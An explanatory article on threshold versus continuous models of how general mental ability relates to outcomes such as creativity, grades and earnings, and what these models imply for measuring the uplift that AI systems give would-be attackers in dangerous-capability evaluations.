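# Threshold and Continuous Models of General Ability, and What They Imply for Evaluating AI Capabilities

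## What threshold and continuous models of ability claim

Threshold and continuous models are competing accounts of how success at a demanding task depends on general mental ability. In a threshold model, ability matters on one side of some level but little on the other, whereas in a continuous model, more ability helps at every level. Psychologists use these models to explain differences between people. For example, they might ask whether a scientist with an IQ of 150 is likely to achieve more than one with an IQ of 125, or whether someone with an IQ of 95 could have become a scientist at all.

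The same disagreement bears on the safety testing of AI systems. Developers test new systems for knowledge and skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but it is not settled whether a higher score on such a test means more danger. Companies have already had to act without an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several of them released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

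*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the best systems came within five points of the company's estimate of human expert performance. Closing that five-point gap would change almost nothing if help to an attacker levels off well short of expert knowledge, but it could change a great deal if attempts nearly always fail without full expert knowledge.

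Writers use "threshold" to mean three different things. The first two are empirical claims about how ability relates to outcomes. A plateau is a level above which further ability adds little or nothing to the outcome, and a floor is a level below which success is very rare. The third, a policy threshold, is a capability level at which a developer or regulator has adopted a rule that stronger safeguards apply.

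### General ability in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. The English psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that researchers have replicated it consistently since. John Carroll re-analysed the test correlations from more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found a general component in every one. This component, called general ability and usually written *g*, typically accounted for about 40% of the differences between people in performance. The remaining differences come from narrower domains such as memory or speed, from skills specific to one test, and from error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

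An IQ score estimates a person's standing on *g*. Test publishers give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores and map the ranks onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly 9% above 120 and about 2% above 130. Because an IQ is a position relative to other people, a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100. This limitation matters for some claims about thresholds but not for others.

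Why the tests correlate remains unknown. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts two readings. The common one is that *g* reflects a real attribute that causes performance on many tests. The alternative is that *g* results from that performance and summarizes the scores, with no single attribute behind it. Floors and plateaus are compatible with either reading, since they describe how an outcome varies with a measured score. Inferring that raising ability would raise the outcome depends more on the causal reading. Researchers have also found a general factor in the test scores of language models, but a similar statistical pattern may have a different cause. Deary and colleagues stress that even in people, *g* leaves out many important cognitive and non-cognitive differences.

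### Dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do serious harm or help someone do it. Zhang lists three methods. In an automated assessment, the system works through a set of tasks and a program scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the system to provide harmful help. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare people who have access to the system with people who do not.

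These tests can miss a capability that exists (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive), as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, since a system that can complete a harmful task may seldom attempt it or may do it unreliably.

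Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with the AI system, and H is the performance of people working without it. A ratio HAI/H of 1 means the system gives no help, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. When people cannot do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. They also want trials to include the AI system working alone, so that researchers can distinguish collaboration from a person just passing on the system's answer. Trials on real weapons would be unethical, so participants work on safe proxy tasks. It is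 also uncertain how well a proxy predicts the real task.

An automated test score thus measures the system's ability, while uplift measures how much that ability helps someone. The dispute over thresholds is about how uplift changes as ability increases.

### The possible shapes

Here *x* is ability and *y* is the outcome, which might be a scientist's output, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm done. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) describes five possible shapes for the link between childhood ability and adult finances: a straight line, accelerating gains, diminishing returns, a U and an inverted U. Its diminishing-returns category includes both gains that shrink and gains that stop. The table separates those two, adds the floor and leaves out the plain U. In the formulas, *b* and *k* are positive constants, *a* is any constant,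 and min(*x*, *c*) is the smaller of *x* and *c*.

| Shape | Simplest formula | What one more unit of ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at *f* | y ≈ 0 if x < f; y = h(x) if x ≥ f, with h left open | Almost nothing below *f*; unspecified above it |
| Plateau at *c* | y = a + b·min(x, c) | Adds *b* up to *c*, then nothing |
| Straight line | y = a + b·x | Adds *b* at every level |
| Diminishing returns | y = a + b·log x, for x > 0 | Always adds something, but less each time |
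| Accelerating curve | y = a + b·e^(kx) | Adds more each time |
| Inverted U with its peak at *m* | y = a − b·(x − m)² | Helps below *m* and hurts above it |

The continuous model claims that the outcome keeps rising with ability, whether the gains are constant, shrinking or growing. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore refutes the model only if it shows that the returns reach zero.

"Monotonic" is a weaker term than "linear", and studies that report a monotonic relation can easily mislead readers. A relation is monotonic if the outcome never falls as ability rises, so a monotonic relation can include a plateau. To exclude a plateau, a study has to show that the relation is strictly monotonic, meaning that the outcome keeps rising over the whole range in question.

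An average slope does not settle the question either. Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of 15 IQ points in youth typically goes with a 20–25% lower risk of later illness and death. We cannot tell from this average whether the step from 130 to 145 brings the same benefit as the step from 85 to 100.

To find the shape, researchers have to look for it. Gladstone and Barrett used the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in a single week of 1970. The participants took eight mental tests at age ten, from which the researchers extracted a general factor, and most of the financial data come from age 46. They started each analysis with a cubic curve,

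y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + b₃x³

and removed the highest power whenever the data gave it no statistically significant support. Savings followed an accelerating curve. By their estimates, the step from average ability to one standard deviation above went with about £17,000 more in savings, and the next standard deviation with about £24,000 more. After they controlled for income, family background and household circumstances, the bend was no longer statistically significant. That is weak evidence for a straight line, though, because the estimated bend shrank by only about a third while the sample lost more than a quarter of its members.

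Debt, by contrast, excluding mortgages and credit cards paid off each month, rose with ability up to about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly IQ 112, and then fell. A quadratic curve has no flat stretch, so it tends to turn downward when the data level off, which can make a plateau look like an inverted U. Gladstone and Barrett guarded against this by fitting separate straight lines on each side of the peak. Debt rose by about £1,060 per standard deviation below the peak and fell by about £1,320 per standard deviation above it, and both slopes were statistically significant. Debt relative to income failed the same check because neither slope was distinguishable from zero.

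They had expected such a pattern because people of low ability may have less access to credit and people of high ability may need it less. If so, the curve reflects opportunity as much as skill at handling money. Ability on its own accounted for under 2% of the variation in savings and under 1% of the variation in debt, so ability can predict very little about individual outcomes even when the shape of the relationship is well established.

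### Floors and plateaus are separate claims

Writers often conflate floors and plateaus. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that diminishing returns might arise because people may need a minimum of ability to process complex financial information, and other factors may predict success better once they have it. The minimum is a floor, but it doesn't imply that ability becomes a weaker predictor above it, which would be a plateau or something close to one. They also mention the well-known claim that ability stops benefiting creativity and academic achievement at an IQ of around 120. This is a plateau claim, and it implies nothing about how people with an IQ of 90 would fare.

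Both claims can hold, both can fail, or either can hold alone. The success rates below are invented, with the floor at an IQ of 110 and the plateau at 130.

| Case | Formula for success (%) | IQ 90 | IQ 110 | IQ 130 | IQ 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor only | max(x, 110) − 110 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Plateau only | min(x, 130) − 80 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Floor and plateau | min(max(x, 110), 130) − 110 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
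| Neither | x − 80 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Finding that nobody with an IQ below 110 succeeds is good evidence of a floor, but it is no evidence about whether people at 150 do better than people at 130. Comparing only people at 130 and 150 can detect a plateau but not a floor. The step that "threshold" most readily brings to mind, where success jumps from nothing to its maximum, is a special case in which the floor and the plateau both exist and occur at the same level, so it needs evidence from both ends of the scale.

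Assumptions about shape can also enter an AI evaluation without anyone defending them. Human trials are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast the uplift from a new model using its scores on public benchmarks, with a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. This is a straight line in every benchmark. Ten more points add the same uplift whether the system started at 20% or at 80%. If all the earlier systems sat below a floor, the fitted line would be nearly flat and would give no warning of the rise beyond it. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the regression as an initial step and keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast is high. With a floor in the way, the forecast would stay low at just the point where a trial was most useful, leaving the spot checks to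 catch the change.

### What depends on the choice of scale

IQ scores rank people, but equal differences in IQ need not be equal differences in ability. The same holds for benchmark scores. A rise from 90% to 95% correct can be described as a gain of five percentage points or as a halving of the errors, and neither description is uniquely right. Only some of the shapes stay the same when the unit changes.

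Suppose that an outcome y equals the base-10 logarithm of ability x, so that abilities of 10, 100 and 1,000 produce outcomes of 1, 2 and 3. Returns diminish steeply, since raising the outcome from 1 to 2 takes 90 units of ability and raising it from 2 to 3 takes 900. If we instead report ability as u = log₁₀ x, the people and their outcomes stay the same, but the relation becomes the straight line y = u. If we report ability as v = √u, the relation becomes y = v², which accelerates. The same facts can therefore produce three of the shapes in the table, depending on the scale used for ability.

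A plateau does not come and go in this way. Let t = φ(x) be any smooth relabelling of ability that always increases with *x*, so that φ′(x), its rate of change, is positive. The slope of the outcome on the new scale is then

dy/dt = (dy/dx) / φ′(x)

Where the old slope is zero, the new one is zero too, so a flat stretch stays flat on any scale that ranks people in the same order. The claim that ability stops helping above an IQ of 120 is therefore either true on all such scales or false on all of them. Positive slopes also stay positive and negative slopes stay negative, so the peak of an inverted U survives. Only whether the slope is growing or shrinking depends on the unit, so the claim that ability has "diminishing returns" is incomplete without one.

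The threshold and continuous models are harder to tell apart in real data. Stretching the top of the ability scale makes a shallow rise in outcomes even shallower, and noise can then hide it. The outcome measure may also flatten the curve. For example, if the outcome is an exam grade, the strongest candidates all receive the top mark, even if they differ in ability.

The choice of scale also matters for outcomes, because the uplift ratio U and the difference in successes can rank two AI systems in opposite orders. With 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, a system that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has a U of 5 and adds 40 successes. A system that raises the rate from 40% to 80% has a U of only 2 but adds 400 successes.

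For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, choose a unit that resolves the ambiguity, the expected harm from each pathway of attack:

E[H] = N × P × h

In this formula, *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. If every success does the same harm, the difference in the number of successes determines the difference in harm. A plateau in *P* does not imply a plateau in danger, because an AI system that no longer improves the odds of an attempt may still lead more people to make one, or make each success more destructive. In their central calculations for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises *N* and *P* but leaves *h* unchanged. They describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to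 support a numerical estimate.

### Policy thresholds

A policy threshold is a conditional promise that a developer will apply certain safeguards, such as restricting access to verified users or withholding the model from the public, if a system's evaluated capabilities in some domain cross a stated level. Zhang describes company safety policies as nested commitments of this kind. Such a threshold is a decision rule and implies nothing about the shape of the underlying curve, such as whether it has a floor or a plateau, just as a speed limit does not mean that crashes begin at that speed. A company that accepts a purely continuous model still has to start applying its safeguards at some level.

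Such rules also differ in which axis they refer to. Some companies define theirs by *x*, what the system can do, and others by *y*, what it adds to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same system can cross one company's capability line without crossing another's harm-based line. They call for common "floors" across the industry, meaning minimum standards for where developers set their rules. This use of "floor" is unrelated to the floor model of ability.

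## The case that ability stops mattering above a certain level

The rationale for the plateau model is that difficult work requires knowledge, persistence, opportunity and luck as well as reasoning, and someone who already reasons well may gain more from an increase in one of these than from reasoning even better. Most of the evidence comes from research on creativity, where psychologists have argued for more than fifty years over whether intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. Supporters also cite the later careers of gifted children and the role of practice among experts. A Swedish study of earnings found that average ability levels off among the best-paid men.

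### Guilford's floor and the IQ 120 rule

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford studied divergent production, the ability to think of many different answers to an open question. In 1967 he wrote that a high IQ does not guarantee high divergent production but is "almost a necessary condition" for it. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) depicts this claim as a triangle on a graph with IQ on the horizontal axis and creativity on the vertical. People with low IQs all have low creativity, while people with high IQs range from low to high. The claim concerns the minimum IQ needed for high creativity, so it leaves open whether an IQ of 150 is better than one of 130.

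A simplified triangle shows how easily such a floor can pass for a plateau. Let ability *x* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let each person's creativity *y* be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to *x*. Average creativity is then

E[y | x] = x / 2

so one more unit of ability adds the same amount at every level. A person needs an ability of at least 0.8 to reach a creativity of 0.8, and above that floor the chance of reaching it keeps growing, from 11% at x = 0.9 to 20% at x = 1. But if we split the group at x = 0.5, the correlation between ability and creativity is about 0.65 in the lower half and only 0.31 in the upper half. The wide scatter among able people weakens the correlation without changing the slope.

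Many later researchers tested Guilford's idea by splitting a sample at a chosen IQ and comparing the correlations on either side. They took a weaker correlation above the cut as a sign that intelligence had stopped helping. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* (2019) traces the prediction of a weaker correlation at high intelligence to Guilford's 1967 book. The triangle implies that prediction, but not a plateau. The usual cut was an IQ of 120, though no theory specifies that number. Writers often associate it with E. Paul Torrance, the American psychologist who developed the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking.

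Splitting the sample also lowers the correlation in the upper group, because IQ varies less among people above 120 than among those below, and a narrower range weakens a correlation. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.30 and the relationship is perfectly linear, the correlation will be about 0.26 below 120 and 0.13 above. Weiss and colleagues add that most tests contain few items hard enough to separate people at the top, so scores there are also less reliable.

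Guilford himself rejected the plateau. In 1973 he and P. R. Christensen plotted scores on 45 tests of divergent production against IQ. According to Weiss and colleagues, 20 of the 25 plots for tasks about meaning were triangular, yet none had a break in the average trend. Guilford and Christensen concluded that creative potential rises gradually from low to high IQ.

### Letting the data choose the level

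The best evidence for a plateau comes from Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, who estimated the breakpoint instead of assuming one. They used segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown point ψ:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂·max(x − ψ, 0)

The slope is β₁ below the breakpoint ψ and β₁ + β₂ above it. The software tries many values of ψ and tests whether the slope changes. In a true plateau, β₁ is positive and β₂ equals −β₁, so the slope above ψ is zero.

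The 297 participants thought of unusual uses for a can, a hairdryer and a knife, and answered questions such as "What can make noise?" Four students rated the originality of the answers. Participants also reported their real-life achievements in eight fields, including literature, music, science and cooking, on a scale from never having tried the field to having sold work in it.

| Outcome | Breakpoint |
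|---|---|
| Number of ideas | IQ of about 85 |
| Originality, lenient criterion (two original ideas) | IQ of about 100 |
| Originality, strict criterion (many original ideas) | IQ of about 120 |
| Real-life creative achievement | None |

These results fit the rationale for a plateau well. The breakpoint rises as the criterion gets stricter, as expected if each task needs a certain amount of reasoning and harder tasks need more. Jauk and colleagues also found that personality predicted creativity better above the breakpoint, which makes sense if reasoning no longer limits people there. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (2017) found a similar pattern in 568 Chinese children, with a breakpoint at an IQ of about 109 for the number of ideas and about 117 for originality.

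If stricter criteria raise the breakpoint, we can infer little about a year-long project from a plateau on a ten-minute puzzle. Real-life achievement is the outcome closest to such projects, and Jauk and colleagues found that intelligence kept helping with it even at fairly high levels. *The Road to Creative Achievement* (2013) gives a reason to expect this, since putting an idea into practice usually takes long planning and elaboration.

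Their test for a threshold was also less strict than the plateau model requires. The correlation had to be significantly stronger below the breakpoint than above it, but it did not have to be zero above it, so data showing only diminishing returns could pass. Because the sample's mean IQ was about 107, probably only 50 or 60 people scored above 120.

Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, suspected a different problem, that some participants did badly on both the IQ test and the creativity tasks, perhaps because they were ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. A few had measured IQs near 60, which seemed odd for people who had answered a newspaper notice or a message on a university mailing list.

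Sorjonen and colleagues simulated 400 people whose true IQ and true creativity were unrelated. To simulate disturbance, they multiplied both of each person's scores by a factor between 0 and 1, which left most people close to their true scores but lowered a few people's scores by up to half. The resulting scores had a significant breakpoint at an IQ of 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and none distinguishable from zero above it. The correlation below 120 arose because the disturbance lowered participants' IQ and creativity scores together. Without disturbance, false thresholds appeared in less than 5% of runs.

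This could also explain why the threshold disappears for real-life achievement, because a tired participant can still report having sold a painting. The simulation proves only that disturbance can produce such a pattern, and Sorjonen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether it did in any particular study.

### Later tests of the creativity threshold

Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two further data sets, covering 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 and 438 adults aged 18 to 49. The Austrians listed original uses for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe, and the adults took six verbal and figural tests. Creativity correlated with intelligence at 0.19 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. Using segmented regression, Weiss and colleagues found no significant change of slope in either group.

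They also checked whether the scatter of creativity scores around the trend line changed as IQ rose, and found that it stayed even. This result bears more on Guilford's floor than on the plateau, because in a triangle the scatter widens with IQ. It fits poorly with *Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (Karwowski, Dul and colleagues, 2016), which reported the necessary-but-not-sufficient pattern in eight studies with 12,255 participants. However, Sorjonen and colleagues warn that the method behind that finding can indicate a strong effect just because the two sets of scores are skewed in opposite directions.

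The third analysis used local structural equation models. These estimate what several creativity tests have in common at successive points along the IQ scale, giving most weight to people near each point. Weiss and colleagues found no systematic change from one point to the next and recommended abandoning the threshold hypothesis.

That recommendation goes further than their data. Only 47 people in the first group and 43 in the second scored above 120, too few to rule out a flatter slope there. The local models stopped at an IQ of about 122, and they estimated how much people varied in creativity rather than how much creativity rises with IQ. Their review of earlier work is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Of the nine studies they list, five reported a threshold, at levels from 85 to 120. Two large studies found no threshold, and these were the best placed to detect one because they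 deliberately included many gifted participants.

Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, had far more data at the top. Their 9,358 Hong Kong students, aged 6 to 20, attended a university enrichment programme and had a median IQ of 120, so about half of them were above the traditional cut. The researchers counted how many uses each student could think of for an everyday object. A bend at 120 was not statistically significant. When they let the data choose, the best bend was at 102, and the slopes on either side were:

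| IQ range | Extra ideas per 10 IQ points |
|---|---|
| Up to 102 | 1.0 |
| Above 102 | 0.3 |

Chiang and colleagues regard this as support for the threshold hypothesis, but the slope above 102 is still reliably greater than zero, so the pattern is one of diminishing returns. Their evidence for any bend is modest. They compared models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The bent line scored only about 2 points better than a straight one, and the straight line scored almost 7 points better than a line with a bend at 120. The best breakpoint also fell with age, from 110 among children under ten to 95 among the oldest students, which makes it hard to treat 102 as a fixed property of the mind.

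Thirty IQ points above 102 go with less than one extra idea, while students typically differ by about seven. A defender of the plateau could fairly say that this slope is too small to matter for the number of ideas, and the plateau model does allow a little benefit above the plateau. But counting ideas ignores their quality, and in both the study by Jauk and colleagues and the study of the Chinese children, the breakpoints were higher for originality than for quantity.

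### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Some researchers explain the threshold with an idea from Spearman, who suggested in 1927 that general ability might play a stronger role at the low end of the scale. This idea, now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns, concerns how closely mental tests correlate with one another, not how much each extra point of ability is worth. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (2021) illustrates it with data from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. A single component accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among children who scored low on verbal reasoning, and 36.2% among those who scored high.

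The correlations can fall in this way while the payoff from ability stays the same. Suppose that a person's score on each test is the sum of general ability *g* and a part *s* specific to that test, and that the specific parts are independent and vary equally. The correlation between any two tests is then

r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(s))

If *g* and *s* have equal variance among low scorers, r is 0.50. If the variance of *s* is twice as large among high scorers and the variance of *g* is unchanged, r falls to 0.33. In both groups, one more unit of *g* still raises every score by one unit. The law would mean that abler people have more uneven profiles, with one person strong in numbers and another in language. It would not determine how much either person gains from more ability.

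*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (2023) describes a possible extension to school results, in which *g* predicts achievement better at low ability and narrower skills predict it better at high ability. School results are outcomes, but *g* could again predict them less well at high ability because the scores are more scattered, not because the slope is flatter. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025) describes a newer method that comes closer to measuring returns. It regresses each test score on both *g* and *g*², and a negative weight on *g*² means that scores rise more slowly as *g* increases. But the outcome is still another mental test, and whether a curve bends depends on the units of the scale.

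Spearman's law of diminishing returns has mixed support. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. Scores on the tests had more in common among the less able children at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, found that illness or low motivation can mimic this pattern.

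### Terman's gifted children and the missing Nobel laureates

In the early 1920s the American psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of 1,528 gifted children in California, whose IQs ranged from 135 to 200 with a mean of 150. He and his successors followed them for decades. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested as boys and turned away, later won it in physics. *A Journey into Chaos* presents the study as perhaps the strongest demonstration that high intelligence and creativity are different things. Supporters of the plateau draw the further conclusion that, above some level, a higher IQ does not make a person more likely to become eminent.

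An absence of laureates is what we should expect even if ability matters enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science and that every winner comes from the top 1% in IQ, which starts at about 135. Each child in Terman's group would then have had a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the expected number of winners would have been 0.15. The probability of no winner at all would have been

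(1 − 0.0001)¹⁵²⁸ ≈ 0.86

The cases of Shockley and Alvarez show that a child who scores below Terman's cut-off can later win a Nobel Prize. But a single test score contains some error, and far more people fall just below a high cut-off than above it. IQs between 120 and 135 are about eight times as common as IQs above 135. If people in the higher group were five times as likely to win, the lower group would still supply about 60% of the winners.

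Finding a plateau requires comparing the share of people who succeed at several levels of ability, and a sample of 1,528 people is far too small to do this for an event as rare as a Nobel Prize. The comparison is possible for more common achievements. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021) cites long-running research on gifted children that links early test scores to later patents, publications and university tenure.

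The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the idea of a plateau in *Outliers* (2008), arguing that beyond an IQ of about 120, extra points bring no measurable real-world advantage. He compared intelligence with height in basketball, where players have to be tall enough, but beyond that other qualities determine who succeeds. He also listed the colleges that American Nobel laureates had attended, many of them good but not among the most selective, and concluded that a future laureate only has to be clever enough to get into a good college.

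The list of colleges has the same weakness as the story of Terman's misses, because good colleges have many more students than the most selective ones. The basketball comparison is also weaker than it looks, because professional teams have already selected their players, and a short player usually needs exceptional skill to be chosen. Height may therefore be a poor predictor of who plays best within the league, even if every player would benefit from being taller.

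### Practice among experts

Gladwell also popularized the work of the Swedish psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that differences even among elite performers closely follow the amount of deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. The three made exceptions for height and body size in some sports but otherwise wrote that "we reject any important role for innate ability" (quoted in Macnamara and Maitra, 2019, *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*).

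If this is right, choosing among trained people by ability is largely pointless. This view is more radical than the plateau model, which accepts that ability matters up to some level. It also concerns something slightly different, since an IQ score measures developed ability, which reflects schooling and upbringing as well as anything innate.

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, reviewed more than 25 years of writing by Ericsson and his co-workers. They found that the definition of deliberate practice was inconsistent and that the standard of evidence seemed to shift, which makes the theory hard to test. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, replied that his critics had ignored the original concept's five fixed criteria. Their 2014 analysis had counted any structured activity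 that people created to improve performance, including lectures and students' solitary study. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) makes the same objection, comparing the mistake to treating every animal as a dog.

Estimates of how much practice contributes depend on how researchers define deliberate practice. If they include hours of ineffective study, they will underestimate its effect. If they count only hours that meet strict criteria, they may have to discard most existing studies, including some that could have refuted the theory.

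Neither definition settles whether ability has a plateau. Suppose that performance depends on ability *x* and hours of practice *p*:

y = a + b·x + d·p

A large *d* means practice matters a lot, but it doesn't limit *b*, so ability could still help experts as much as beginners. Ability might also make each hour of practice more productive, in which case the abler of two people who practise equally would pull further ahead over time. To show a plateau, researchers would have to compare experts who had practised equally and find that those with more ability performed no better.

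## The case that demanding fields require a minimum level of ability

The argument for a minimum level of ability is that effort can replace ability when a subject is mostly memorizing facts, but not when students have to understand difficult abstract material. If that is right, help from an AI system might matter most when it raises someone above the minimum. Guilford made a similar claim about creativity, but university grades provide a more direct test because many students take the same entrance exam and then attempt the same hard courses.

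### Physics and mathematics students at Oregon

Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics*, analysed five years of University of Oregon student records. They compared scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with students' average grades in advanced courses in their major. Each SAT section is scored from 200 to 800, and grade averages run from 0 to 4, where 4 is an A and 3 is a B. They defined success as an average above 3.5, which requires about equal numbers of As and Bs and is roughly what doctoral programmes expect.

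No physics or mathematics student with an SAT mathematics score below about 600 averaged 3.5 in advanced courses. That standard was not especially high, since the average advanced grade in these departments was about 3.2. In history, English, sociology and biology, some students whose combined mathematics and reading scores were well below the national average of 1,000 got above 3.5, and a few got 4.0. Hsu and Schombert suggest that these students made up for lower ability with hard work, but that in physics and mathematics even the most determined students could not make up for a score below 600.

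A score of 600 was at about the 75th percentile of exam takers and, by Hsu and Schombert's rough estimate, the 85th percentile of the whole population. The 85th percentile would correspond to an IQ of about 116 if the exam ranked people exactly as an IQ test does. But the score may partly reflect schooling. Hsu and Schombert take no position on whether it does, but they note that if preparation is the problem, an extra year of basic mathematics might bring a student above the minimum.

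Only a small fraction of students who scored near 600 succeeded. The share rose steadily at higher scores, and an even chance of success probably required a score well above 700. The Oregon results therefore fit a model in which success requires a minimum level of ability and more ability keeps helping above that minimum.

But the sample was small. In a companion paper, *Data Mining the University*, Hsu and Schombert (2010) list only 60 mathematics and 77 physics graduates and call the evidence "modest". The averages and spreads they report imply that about 30 of these 137 students scored below 600. If grades rose linearly with scores, with normally distributed scatter and the correlations of 0.40 to 0.46 that they found between total SAT scores and grades, we would expect about three of the 30 to get above 3.5. The chance of seeing none would be about 3%. That is mildly surprising, but they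 chose 600 after seeing where the successes stopped, which makes an empty region easier to find. The comparison with other subjects is also uneven, because English and history had 572 and 500 graduates and so many more chances for an unusual student to appear.

To get more data, Hsu and Schombert examined 826 term grades from a year-long introductory physics course, whose students came from several majors and included some who never graduated. They found a similar cut-off at an SAT score just below 600, but the chance of earning an A in any single term rose almost linearly with the score.

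They explain the sharp cut-off by the number of courses. A future doctoral student takes at least 16 terms of advanced physics and mathematics, and an average above 3.5 requires at least 8 As. If *p* is the chance of an A in one course, and courses are independent, the chance of succeeding overall is

P(at least 8 As) = Σ C(16, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 16

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* courses end in an A.

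| Chance of an A in one course | Chance of at least 8 As in 16 courses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 86% |

Halving the chance of an A from 40% to 20% makes overall success about 40 times less likely. On this account, the apparent minimum level of ability comes from a continuous relationship between ability and grades, compounded over many courses, and it would change if doctoral programmes required 4 As or 12.

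The calculation makes the cut-off look too sharp, though, because it gives everyone with the same SAT score the same chance of an A. Suppose a fifth of low scorers work hard enough to have a 60% chance in each course, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance is still 20%, but about 17% of the group would succeed overall instead of 0.7%. Hsu and Schombert attribute high grades among low scorers in other subjects to differences in effort, so they have reason to expect some such variation in physics too.

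### How necessary condition analysis works

Correlations cannot show whether a subject requires a minimum level of ability. At the University of Oregon, the correlation between SAT scores and grades was 0.40 in both physics, where Hsu and Schombert found a cut-off, and sociology, where they found none. Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, proposed a method based on the edge of the data instead of the average trend.

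The researcher first plots each person as a point, with ability on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical. If high outcomes require high ability, the upper-left corner will be empty. The next step is to draw a ceiling line between the empty corner and the data. The simplest version starts at the lowest ability score and moves right, stepping up whenever it meets someone with a better outcome than everyone further left. The effect size is then

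d = C / S

where *C* is the area above the ceiling line and *S* is the area of the rectangle that just contains all the points.

Take six invented students:

| SAT mathematics score | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 700 | 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The rectangle is 250 points wide and 2 grades high, so *S* is 500. The empty area above the ceiling line is:

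| Range of scores | Height of ceiling | Distance to 4.0 | Empty area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500–550 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 550–650 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 650–700 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 700–750 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

*C* is therefore 225 and *d* is 0.45. For finely graded measures, Dul prefers a straight line fitted through the corners of the steps, which usually leaves a few points above it. That line gives a *d* of about 0.35 here. The result depends heavily on a few people near the edge. Adding one student with a score of 550 and an average of 4.0 lowers the stepped version of *d* from 0.45 to 0.20.

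Dul suggests treating values of *d* below 0.1 as small, 0.1 to 0.3 as medium and 0.3 to 0.5 as large. For a yes-or-no verdict, he recommends rejecting the claim of necessity if *d* is below 0.1. He also warns that an empty corner of a scatter plot does not establish a cause. For example, in data from the German region of Oldenburg, years with few nesting storks never had many human births, and *d* was 0.73.

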